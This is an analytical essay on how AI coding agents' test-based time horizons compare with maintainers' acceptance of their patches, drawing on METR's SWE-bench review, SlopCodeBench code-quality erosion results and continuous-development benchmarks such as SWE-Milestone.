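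The faults maintainers found in passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. With Opus 4, the share of accepted patches barely rose, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

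These results are for first drafts that the agents wrote in one attempt without feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems and doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of acceptable work.

### Horizons by tests and by maintainers

In an appendix, METR fitted the usual logistic curve twice for each model, once to the test results and once to the maintainers' decisions. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two resulting horizons, calculated from rounded values. For Sonnet 4.5, METR's own figure for this ratio is roughly 7.

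| Model | Horizon by tests ($H$) | Horizon by maintainers ($R$) | $H/R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

The ratio is higher for every later model than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the accumulating-defects model would predict. But most of the trend comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low ratio. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, the ratios are 5, 9, 20 and 6. GPT-5's value of 20 probably has little to do with its date or its measured horizon, because almost as many of its patches passed the tests as Sonnet 4.5's (61 against 63), but maintainers liked its code less.

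The tasks also cover too narrow a range of lengths to estimate these horizons well. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks on AI models, counts 194 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that take a person less than 15 minutes, 261 that take 15 minutes to an hour, 42 that take one to four hours and three that take longer. The benchmark gives only these bands, so METR had to represent each by a single length. All five of the maintainers' horizons fall inside the shortest band, which doesn't distinguish two-minute tasks from ten-minute ones. Whether a model's horizon is estimated at two minutes or eight therefore depends largely on how the curve extends into that band.

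Fitting a logistic curve to the maintainers' decisions assumes that they would accept nearly everything on the smallest tasks. If they actually reject a fixed share at every length, the curve has the wrong shape. Comparing the two fitted curves would also produce a length effect almost automatically, because both start at 100% and cross 50% at different lengths. With Sonnet 4.5's two horizons and $\beta$ equal to 1 in both curves, acceptance of passing solutions would be 58% on eight-minute tasks, 34% on half-hour tasks and 21% on two-hour tasks, a decline that nobody observed.

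A constant acceptance rate of 55% produces a sevenfold ratio even without a length effect. The comparison is rough because 55% is the average over five models, and because METR mentions no golden-baseline correction when describing how it fitted the maintainers' curves. If those curves use the raw decisions, the ratio includes some strictness that reviewers also showed towards human code. If SWE-bench also has Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, that could also have raised the ratio for models after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model with both horizons in that range.

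METR estimated that the horizon's doubling time was 9.8 months shorter when judged by tests than when judged by maintainers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer. That range includes both a maintainer-based horizon that has almost stopped growing and one that grows faster than the test-based horizon. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the horizons. Over the roughly 15 months between the oldest and newest models, the test-based horizon doubled 3.6 times and the maintainer-based horizon doubled twice, from 2 minutes to 8. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's maintainer-based horizon had been one minute instead of two, there would have been three doublings. METR advises against drawing conclusions about the trend from these horizons.

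### Why a slower rise in acceptance is ambiguous

METR's main evidence on the trend uses scores instead of horizons. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. This looks like the sort of widening gap that accumulating defects would cause.

A constant multiplier has the same effect. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the passing solutions, so $q = 0.5$. When the test score is 40%, 20% of attempts are acceptable and the gap is 20 points. When the test score rises to 70%, 35% of attempts are acceptable and the gap is 35 points, although $q$ hasn't changed. In general, if $q$ is constant, each one-point rise in the test score widens the gap by $1-q$ points.

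Based on the counts of passing patches, test scores rose from about 32% for the oldest model to 66% for the newest, and a straight line through all five models rises by roughly 28 points a year. If $q$ had stayed at its corrected average of 55%, the gap would have widened by 12 or 13 points a year, more than the 9.6 that METR measured. With the uncorrected figures, the predicted widening is also larger than the measured one, at 18 points a year compared with 15.5. There is therefore no sign that the share of passing patches that maintainers accept has fallen. It may have risen a little, but the standard errors are too large to tell.

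The steady acceptance rate is consistent with both the constant-factor model and the accumulating-defects model, because all five AI models attempted the same 95 issues. If $D$ had stayed at half an hour throughout, maintainers would have accepted half of the passing solutions to half-hour tasks from every AI model, old or new, while the ratio $H/R$ would still have risen as $H$ grew. The two explanations predict different acceptance rates only when tasks get longer along with the agents' horizons, and SWE-bench Verified has too few long tasks to distinguish them.

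The trend also depends on which models and repositories are included. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest, but narrowed by 12 in scikit-learn, with a standard error of 10. These standard errors don't account for the choice of models, and with five models, adding or dropping one can matter more than the noise within any of them.

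### Did acceptance improve at all?

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further, arguing from the maintainers' acceptance rates alone that these rates haven't risen since early 2025. If that were right, the real horizon would have stayed the same while the horizon measured by tests kept growing.

The author compares three descriptions of the five acceptance rates: a straight line that slopes upwards, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. The author leaves out one model at a time, fits each description to the other four and checks how well it predicts the missing one. No change predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the slope.

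The square roots of the scores give typical prediction errors of about 11 percentage points for the slope and the step, and 10 for no change. A difference of around one point, from five data points, can't distinguish slow progress from none. The method also penalizes sloping lines when the data are this sparse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model, so leaving it out means extending a line through four closely spaced models far back in time, and small errors in the slope become large errors in the prediction. The no-change description, which scores best, implies that nothing improved even between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successors, which contradicts the post's own preferred reading.

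Critics replied that the choice of models hides the improvement. GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model in the sample, so its low acceptance rate may reflect how that company's model writes code more than it reflects progress over time. The Anthropic models alone do improve from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, at least in the kinds of fault that maintainers found. Others pointed out that producing a mergeable patch at the first attempt is hard even for people, and that the sample stops just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear improvement. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges those reports but notes that people made similar claims throughout 2025, and that nobody had measured acceptance of the newer models with the same care.

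### An earlier review with much larger changes

METR's earlier *Research Update* (August 2025) tested the same idea on a smaller scale, using 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing library hypothesis. Each issue had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests, and 38% (±19 points) of its attempts passed. The researchers discarded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub, then reviewed 15 of the remaining patches. None could be merged as it stood, including four that had passed every test.

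All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar errors, two had other quality problems, and one was missing core functionality. Apart from missing core functionality, these faults were about as common among the passing patches as among the 11 that failed. If this pattern holds more widely, an agent could get much better at passing tests without improving its documentation or formatting.

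Reviewers in the August study also estimated how long a person would need to make each of the 15 patches mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all the patches and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, with a minimum of 15 minutes among those four. METR puts the 26 minutes at about a third of the time the original work took, so even a rejected patch might save a good deal of effort, not counting the time needed to read it. These figures are rough guesses from reviewers who weren't the original authors. The time for the original work is also a 1.3-hour average across all the tasks, so if the four with passing patches were shorter than average, repairs would have taken more than a third of the original time.

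Repair time might stay at a third of the task as tasks grow from one hour to ten, or its share might grow. If the share grows, patches save proportionally less work on longer tasks, even when each fault is easy to fix. The August study's four patches are too few to split by length, so they don't show which of these happens.

Across the two reviews, acceptance seems to fall with length. The human changes averaged more than 500 lines in the August study and about 17 in the March 2026 study. Maintainers accepted a fair share of the small patches, while the August reviewers accepted none of the large ones. Both studies included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the comparison isn't entirely between different models.

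But zero out of four is weak evidence. The 95% upper bound on the true acceptance rate is about 53%, since at that rate four rejections in a row would happen one time in 20. The later study's raw rate of 37% is the fairer comparison, because the August study had no golden baseline. At that rate, four rejections in a row would happen about one time in six.

The standards also differed. The August reviewers were METR's own staff, who knew that an AI had written the patches and rejected any patch with a fault in one of five categories. Nobody checked how many human changes would have met the same standard. One of the categories was inadequate test coverage. All four patches that passed the tests had this fault, which the 2026 maintainers had instructions to ignore. The test coverage requirement alone could explain the whole difference between the two results. The projects may also matter, since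 METR describes both as mature, with very high standards for documentation and testing.

### Acceptance by patch size in everyday use

Public GitHub records offer far larger samples, and they show that projects are less likely to merge agents' larger changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two studies from the same year that found this pattern, one by Destefanis and colleagues and one by Ehsani and colleagues. Destefanis and colleagues found it for every agent they examined.

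These results don't show that $q$ falls with task length. They include changes that fail their tests, and agents fail more tests on longer tasks. Size also depends partly on the agent's style. If an agent writes 400 lines where 40 would do, a short task produces a large change, and the maintainer may be rejecting the bloat. Reviewers can also object to size itself. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) lists it among the reasons for rejection, alongside cases in which another developer had already made the change or someone had submitted the pull request only to check something. Because a large human change gives a reviewer just as much to read, evidence of accumulating defects would require acceptance to fall faster with size for agents than for people on comparable tasks.

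Everyday merge rates are also much higher than METR's. The same 2025 study found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with an agent's help and 91.0% of human ones, so the agents reached 92% of the human rate, compared with about 55% in METR's corrected figures. Much of the difference probably comes from who accepts the pull requests. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025 and found that 78.9% involved only one developer, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Typically that person gives the agent the task, reads the result, edits a few lines and merges it. Developers also choose which tasks to hand over, and a failed attempt may never become a pull request.

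A merge doesn't guarantee good work either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 performance fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. Nine either gave no significant speedup on the main workload or slowed it down. Nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover. Merge rates can stay high while defects build up, because maintainers may not discover the defects for months.

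### Newer models and larger tasks

Repeating METR's review on SWE-bench Verified with 2026 models would no longer tell us much about horizons. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 as passing 98% of the tasks under 15 minutes, 97% of those up to an hour and 90% of those from one to four hours, so its measured horizon is far longer than nearly all the tasks in the benchmark. OpenAI also warned in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems and solutions had appeared in training data. A model that remembers the human solution could pass both the tests and the review without being able to do similar work elsewhere.

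The closest thing to a maintainers' review of newer models is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what would make them merge or refuse a solution. Some of their criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. The others, such as readability, only add to the score. Tests, scripts and a language model apply the criteria to the agents' patches, which the maintainers don't read.

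One task asks for a function that prints all of a C++ program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 regularly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. The maintainer still made this a blocker, because if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, only the first line of each long warning will go there.

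Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues made tasks harder by tightening the quality criteria, and the patches are smaller than in some easier benchmarks, so the drop isn't a length effect. The scores aren't values of $q$, because a solution gets zero for either failing the hidden tests or breaking a design rule, and one that clears every blocker can still lose points for readability. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that models run in different agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, so comparing two models partly means comparing those programs.

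A later edition, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), did use larger tasks. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1, and its codebases are a quarter larger. Every model in the published comparison scored lower on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5% to 26.3%, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%.

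Apart from the change in size, though, the new tasks also have 43% more blockers, more demanding standards for thoroughness and a different mix of projects. Extra blockers alone can lower scores a lot. If an agent had the same independent chance of clearing each one, 43% more of them would reduce a pass rate of 55% to about 43%, a larger drop than Opus 5.5's. Real blockers overlap, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it could still explain much of the drop for the best models.

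The weaker models lost a far larger share of their scores. Kimi K3 kept 40% of its version 1.1 score and Opus 5.5 kept 83%, although the two had been only about ten points apart on that version. If the larger changes caused even part of this difference, the best models lose less of their scores as tasks grow, which is consistent with a longer $D$. Stricter criteria could also produce the difference. To separate the two explanations, Cognition would have to compare large and small tasks under equally strict criteria and count only solutions that pass the behavioural tests.

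## How code quality changes as agents extend their own code

The accumulating-defects model assumes that faults build up during a long project. This could plausibly begin when an agent takes a shortcut that passes the tests. In its next change, the agent copies the shortcut or works around it, since rewriting working code takes longer and might break something. After several rounds, the program has near-identical code in several places and most of its branching logic in a few very long functions, though it may have passed its tests the whole time.

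*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern by making agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch to meet the specification at a problem's first checkpoint, then extends its existing code to meet a new specification at each later one.

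### A search tool in five steps

In the problem code_search, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first specification requires the tool to find exact text and regular expressions (text patterns with wildcards) in Python files and print a record of each match. The second adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns that match the structure of code, in which a placeholder such as `$X` stands for any one element and must stand for the same text each time it appears. Plain text matching can't do this reliably, so the tool needs a parser for each language. The fourth adds selector rules and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

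The agent doesn't see later specifications in advance. Code that assumes Python throughout will satisfy the first specification but need rewriting at the second and again at the fifth. An agent that puts each language behind a common interface from the start can add more languages easily.

*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski's post about an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark, examines the code that agents wrote at the third step. Orlanski would have used a short loop that passes the text to each rule in turn, so that adding a new kind of rule requires no change to the loop. GPT-5.2-Codex instead added a second loop below the existing one in the same function and pasted in two more copies of the code that builds a match record, which left the function more than 140 lines long. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made the old loop skip the new rules and handled them elsewhere, which left four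 places to update whenever the format of a match record changes. Claude Opus 4.5 did better by adding a branch to the existing function and keeping the new logic in its own class, although the function then copied every result field by field just to add a label.

Shortcuts like these can stay in the code for a long time. At checkpoint 3 of circuit_eval, a problem about digital circuits, Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function for reading numbers. At checkpoint 4 it had to allow for unknown digits, so it copied the function and made small changes, producing a second function of 75 lines. It left both unchanged through checkpoint 8 while adding more than 4,500 lines of other code.

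### How the benchmark scores correctness and quality

Orlanski and colleagues specify only a program's outward behaviour and hide the tests, so the agent chooses its own design and has to infer edge cases from the specification. Under the strict rule, an agent solves a checkpoint only if its program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The best of the 15 models, GPT 5.5, solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). It solved 28.1% when only the new tests at each checkpoint were counted. It passed the tests of core features, which the specification states or shows explicitly, at 66.8% of checkpoints. No model solved every checkpoint of any problem.

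The researchers also compute two quality scores that don't depend on the tests. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity ($CC$), the number of independent paths through a function, which rises by one with each simple yes-or-no decision. Each function $f$ gets a complexity mass that also depends on its number of lines of code ($SLOC$):

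$$\text{mass}(f)=CC(f)\times\sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

$$\text{erosion}=\frac{\text{total mass of functions with } CC>10}{\text{total mass of all functions}}$$

In the forge problem, the mass of Opus 4.7's main function rose from about 80 to about 1,425 over eight checkpoints, as the function grew from 38 lines with a complexity of 13 to 240 lines with a complexity of 92. If the program's simple functions had a combined mass of 80 throughout and there were no other complicated ones, erosion would have risen from 50% to 95%. Part of the growth came from a hand-written loop that replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The loop handles seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where one helper function would have been enough.

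Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{verbosity}=\frac{\text{lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code}}{\text{all lines of code}}$$

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to identify the wasteful patterns, such as needless checks for empty lists and variables used only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

### What happened over successive checkpoints

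Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%, where a trajectory is one agent's run through one problem. The average program began with 3.6 functions with a complexity of at least 10 and ended with 23.7. The complexity of its most complicated function rose from 27.5 to 69.

Verbosity rose because agents copied code. Duplication grew by 96% over a trajectory, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. If maintainers reject code for both faults, duplication would lower acceptance more in longer projects, while wasteful patterns would lower it by a similar amount at any project length, as in the constant-factor model.

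### The comparison with human projects

To find out whether this decline is normal, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history, 13,667 in total. Agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68 and verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the latest versions of the human projects. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average.

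| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 (median) |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 (median) |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |
| Share with rising verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |

By these figures, erosion grew five times as fast per step in agents' code as in the human projects, and verbosity about six and a half times as fast. But the steps can be very different amounts of work. For the agents, a step is a checkpoint that adds a substantial set of features, while for the human projects it is the interval between two sampled commits, which might cover a one-line fix in a hobby project or a year of work in a large one.

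Total change is a fairer comparison than change per step. Over an average problem, which has 5.4 checkpoints, erosion in an agent's code rises by about 0.12 and verbosity by about 0.06. Over the average human project, which has 29 sampled commits, erosion rises by about 0.15 and verbosity by about 0.06 at the median rates. Agents' code therefore declined about as much in four or five extensions as a typical human project did over its sampled history. For projects with long histories, the ratio of five probably understates the difference per hour of work.

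The human projects, however, were mostly past their early stages, whereas the agents started with an empty folder. A few new features can change the proportions of a small program much more than those of a large one. Young human projects might also decline quickly before their developers reorganise them. Erosion depends little on a project's popularity, as roughly measured by GitHub stars. It averages 0.33 for projects with fewer than 100 stars and 0.37 for those with at least 10,000. This doesn't rule out an effect of age, though, because an obscure project can still be old. The best control would be to have people extend their own code through the same 36 series of specifications.

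The growth rates also imply that most of the difference in quality between agent and human code was there from the start. If erosion rose steadily by 0.12 around an average of 0.68, it began near 0.62 and ended near 0.74. The agents' excess over the human average was then 0.28 at the first checkpoint and 0.40 at the last, so about 70% of the final excess did not come from repeated extension. For verbosity, the share is nearly 80%. In the formula that combined both kinds of fault, the initial excess would lower $q_0$, the acceptance rate on very short tasks, and only the later growth would affect the acceptance half-length $D$.

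*SWE-CI* (2026) partly answers the objection about starting from nothing, because its agents work on existing human-built projects. Each task gives them an old version of a project and tests from a later version. According to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), an architect agent turns the test failures into written requirements, and a programmer agent changes the code. They repeat this until the tests pass or they reach the round limit. *SWE-CI* tested 20 models from eight providers, and they struggled to sustain quality over many changes, especially to avoid regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

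The trouble with repeated changes therefore isn't confined to programs that agents designed. *SWE-CI* defines maintainability as passing tests after future modifications, so it counts only failures that tests reveal. When such failures happen within a long task, they shorten both the measured horizon and the real one. Orlanski and colleagues also object that agents that inherit a human design never face the consequences of their own early decisions. *SWE-CI* is more useful for judging how well agents maintain sound code than whether they produce it, which *SlopCodeBench* tests more directly.

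### Asking agents for cleaner code

The agents might have written poor code simply because they were following instructions. The baseline prompt asked for a program that fully solves the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." An agent that follows this literally has no reason to reorganise its code.

Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The clean-code prompt listed faults to avoid, including oversized functions, heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and long chains of if-else branches. The planning prompt contained instructions to plan first, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

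| Model | Erosion: baseline | Erosion: clean-code | Erosion: planning | Strict pass: baseline | Strict pass: clean-code | Strict pass: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

Both prompts produced much better code on average, and with the clean-code prompt, code from GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had less erosion than the human average. Most of the improvement was present at the first checkpoint. Quality then still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and Orlanski and colleagues conclude that the prompts had little effect on the rate of decline. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the clean-code prompt, whose code was better at the end of the problems than at the start.

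If maintainers' acceptance follows these scores, better instructions would raise $q_0$ and leave $D$ roughly unchanged, so they would lengthen the real horizon without changing its trend.

Two details of the experiment weaken this reading. From the second checkpoint onwards, the clean-code prompt also told agents to focus only on adding the new features. That discourages them from tidying old code, even though tidying would slow the decline. The planning prompt did ask for refactoring, but only as the last of four steps. Orlanski and colleagues report that in an experiment by Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), code converged towards stable structures when language models repeatedly refactored it for readability. If agents were regularly told to clean up, the quality of their code might therefore level off instead of continuing to decline as it did here.

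Erosion scores can't exceed 1, so code that starts at 0.65 has much less room to get worse than code that starts at 0.2. Equal rises from those two starting points don't represent equal amounts of new bad code.

The two prompts made the code cleaner but raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. The strict pass rate also fell, by 2.4 points with the clean-code prompt and 3.6 with the planning prompt. GPT 5.5 accounts for most of the drop. It solved 29 checkpoints without either prompt, 18 with the clean-code prompt and 16 with the planning prompt.

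### From quality scores to acceptance

Neither verbosity nor erosion measures whether maintainers would accept the code. METR's reviewers rejected many patches for poor code quality, and some might well have objected to a 140-line function with the same passage pasted in three times. But a high score can also result from a deliberate choice. Hugging Face's transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, above the agents' average, because its developers keep a separate, largely duplicated file for each family of AI models. Scikit-learn, whose maintainers took part in METR's review, has a very low verbosity of 0.094 but an above-average erosion of 0.407.

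The erosion formula also has an abrupt cut-off, so a function with a complexity of 10 adds nothing to erosion, while one with 11 counts in full. An agent can therefore lower its score by splitting a function in two, even if the halves make no sense separately. The verbosity rules partly reflect wasteful habits that the researchers saw in agents' code. Rules built around people's bad habits might narrow the difference in level between agents' code and people's.

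A program can also look cleaner because it does less. Comparing OpenAI models on code_search, Orlanski found that GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2's tangled logic with a neat lookup table but dropped two features that GPT-5.2 supported. The conditional acceptance rate $q$ avoids this problem by counting only solutions that pass their tests. *SlopCodeBench* scores the quality of all the code that agents produce, and even the best model failed the strict rule at 85% of checkpoints. The decline in quality is therefore mostly in code that the tests would have rejected. Quality might decline more slowly in code that passes, if agents pass where they understand the program best.

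The agent also started each checkpoint without the earlier conversation. It had its old code but no memory of why it had written it that way, which makes it easier to overlook a helper function and write another. The working folder carried over between checkpoints, so the agent could have left itself notes. Losing the conversation could make the decline look worse than it would be in one continuous session, but in ordinary use, too, a new session or a different agent often takes over a project.

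The hidden specifications may matter more for time horizons. METR gives an agent the full specification at the start of a long task. In code_search, the agent has to choose a design before it receives the requirements for structural patterns and five more languages. Some of the decline may come from this uncertainty rather than from the amount of work. If so, the decline would be smaller in a project of the same length with a full specification. Real projects lie between these two cases, because users keep asking for things that nobody planned.

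### Whether newer models' code declines more slowly

If maintainers' acceptance follows these scores, $D$ can keep pace with $H$ only if each new model's code quality declines more slowly per checkpoint than its predecessor's.

Published results mostly give each model's average quality over all checkpoints. In the table, the high-effort results come from Orlanski and colleagues, and the extra-high-effort results come from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. Snorkel AI, a data company and one of the benchmark's funders, had extended the leaderboard to newer models by November 2026. All the runs shown are consistent with the baseline prompt.

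| Model | Effort | Strict pass | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | high | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | high | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | high | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT 6 Sol | extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT 6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
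| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Quality hasn't improved steadily with capability. Code from OpenAI's models became much less eroded from GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5, but erosion returned to GPT 5.2 Codex's level with GPT 6 Sol. Code from Anthropic's models got slightly worse over three versions of Opus, then improved a great deal. Verbosity has fallen more consistently, and GPT 6 Astra's is below the average for human projects. The strict pass rate has risen slowly, with GPT 6 Astra solving only three more checkpoints than GPT 5.5.

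Some of these differences come from the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before and during its work, because the older models in the table ran at a lower setting than the newer ones. At medium effort, erosion was 0.70 instead of 0.50 for Opus 5.5, and 0.70 instead of 0.56 for GPT 6 Astra. Effort can therefore change erosion about as much as a new generation of models does. Opus 5.5 solved slightly more checkpoints at medium effort (14.3%), even though its code was worse.

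Scores from different editions of the benchmark aren't always comparable either. In October 2026, Snorkel AI listed GPT 5.5's verbosity as 0.269, and by November the figure for what appears to be the same run was 0.319. Orlanski also defined erosion and verbosity differently in an earlier post.

Average erosion can fall because the code starts out better or because it gets worse more slowly. Erosion rises by only about 0.12 over a typical problem, so stopping the decline completely would lower an agent's average by about 0.06. The average fell by 0.26 from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5. Unless Opus 4.7's code declined much faster than usual, most of that improvement must come from better code at the first checkpoint. The clean-code prompt has a similar effect.

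Direct evidence on the rate of decline is more limited. Orlanski and colleagues plotted six leading models' scores over the course of the problems and found similar trends across companies. Orlanski's earlier post gives figures for four models on a related measure, the Gini coefficient of function length, which is 0 when all functions are equally long and approaches 1 when one function holds nearly all the code. It rose by 0.073 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.065 for its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, a difference too small to mean much. Those models are also several generations old. GPT 5.4's code improved under the clean-code prompt, so decline isn't inevitable, but code from GPT 5.5, a more capable model, got worse over the same problems with the same prompt.

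## Whether accumulated defects make later work fail

The patched date library had three kinds of fault. Returning an empty value for 31 April is a functional error, which a later test or a user may expose. The copied date reader makes the code harder to change. The misnamed file breaks the project's standards, which a reviewer will notice but a test won't detect.

A functional error can make later work fail directly, because new code that calls the faulty date reader gets the wrong answer. Code that is hard to change can also cause failures, but only if the next agent makes a mistake when changing it. Departures from project standards make code less likely to be accepted but don't affect later test results.

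Test scores already include some of this damage, because a mistake that makes the final tests fail shortens both horizons. Such a mistake doesn't raise the ratio between them, and in the accumulating-defects model, shortening $H$ while $D$ stays the same lowers $H/R$. Defects raise the ratio only if they are still hidden when the final tests run.

### Isolated tasks and continuous development

The largest reported drop comes from *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw. It divides parts of the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 graded milestones. Each milestone is a coherent piece of development, such as moving to a new version of a database library, and changes an average of 570 lines in 27 files. The researchers estimate that most milestones would take a person one to three days. Each project has between 9 and 23 milestones,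 so a whole series represents weeks of work.

In isolated mode, the agent starts each milestone from the developers' code. In continuous mode, it keeps building on its own code, and new milestones become available once it has submitted the ones they depend on. The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. Recall is the share of a milestone's new tests that the agent's code passes, and precision is the share of changed test results that are improvements rather than breakages.

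The current version of the paper reports the same figures as the first. Scores are above 80% in isolation, but the best continuous score is 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source agent program OpenHands. No agent got more than 13.4% of milestones completely right in continuous mode. The drop was steepest in scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Both modes use the same milestones, so the difficulty of the milestones can't explain the drop.

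But some of the drop comes from how failures are counted. The tests that must keep passing at each milestone include tests of earlier features, so a feature the agent got wrong in the second milestone can lower its precision in the tenth, even if its work on the tenth is perfect. Deng and colleagues traced Opus 4.6's failures through each series and found that inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share.

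The two modes differ in more than the starting code. In continuous mode, the agent works through the whole series with one running memory, which its software condenses whenever it gets too long. The agent also has to watch a queue of tasks and can't revise a milestone after submitting it. The isolated scores are high partly because of how the researchers built the benchmark. Annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone in isolation and added missing details to the specifications. After several rounds, leading models typically scored 80% to 90%. The annotators also replayed whole series to find gaps that appear only there.

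Even so, agents did get worse at the new work itself. An average score above 80% requires an average recall of at least two thirds, even with perfect precision, but the highest recall in continuous mode was 56.3%. This shortfall of at least 10 points is a better guide to the harm to later work than the 40-point drop in the score. The long session may account for some of the shortfall.

Some of the agent's changes passed all the new tests but left the code worse. In the command shell nushell, the developers stored the expected result of a type check as structured data that other code could inspect. The agent stored it as plain text and left 35 lines of duplicate logic in place. Deng and colleagues describe such changes as debt that compounds, but their scores don't measure how often these changes caused later failures.

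### The same task from two starting points

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of inherited code much better. They built 100 sequences of three real changes each from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once on code containing the developers' earlier changes and once on code containing its own. The instructions, model, tests and limits stayed the same, and every attempt began in a fresh session. Five agent programs and two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

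Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 7.2. When all tests of earlier changes also had to pass, the difference grew to 14.0 points. It came entirely from cases in which the agent's earlier code was already failing tests:

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
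|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
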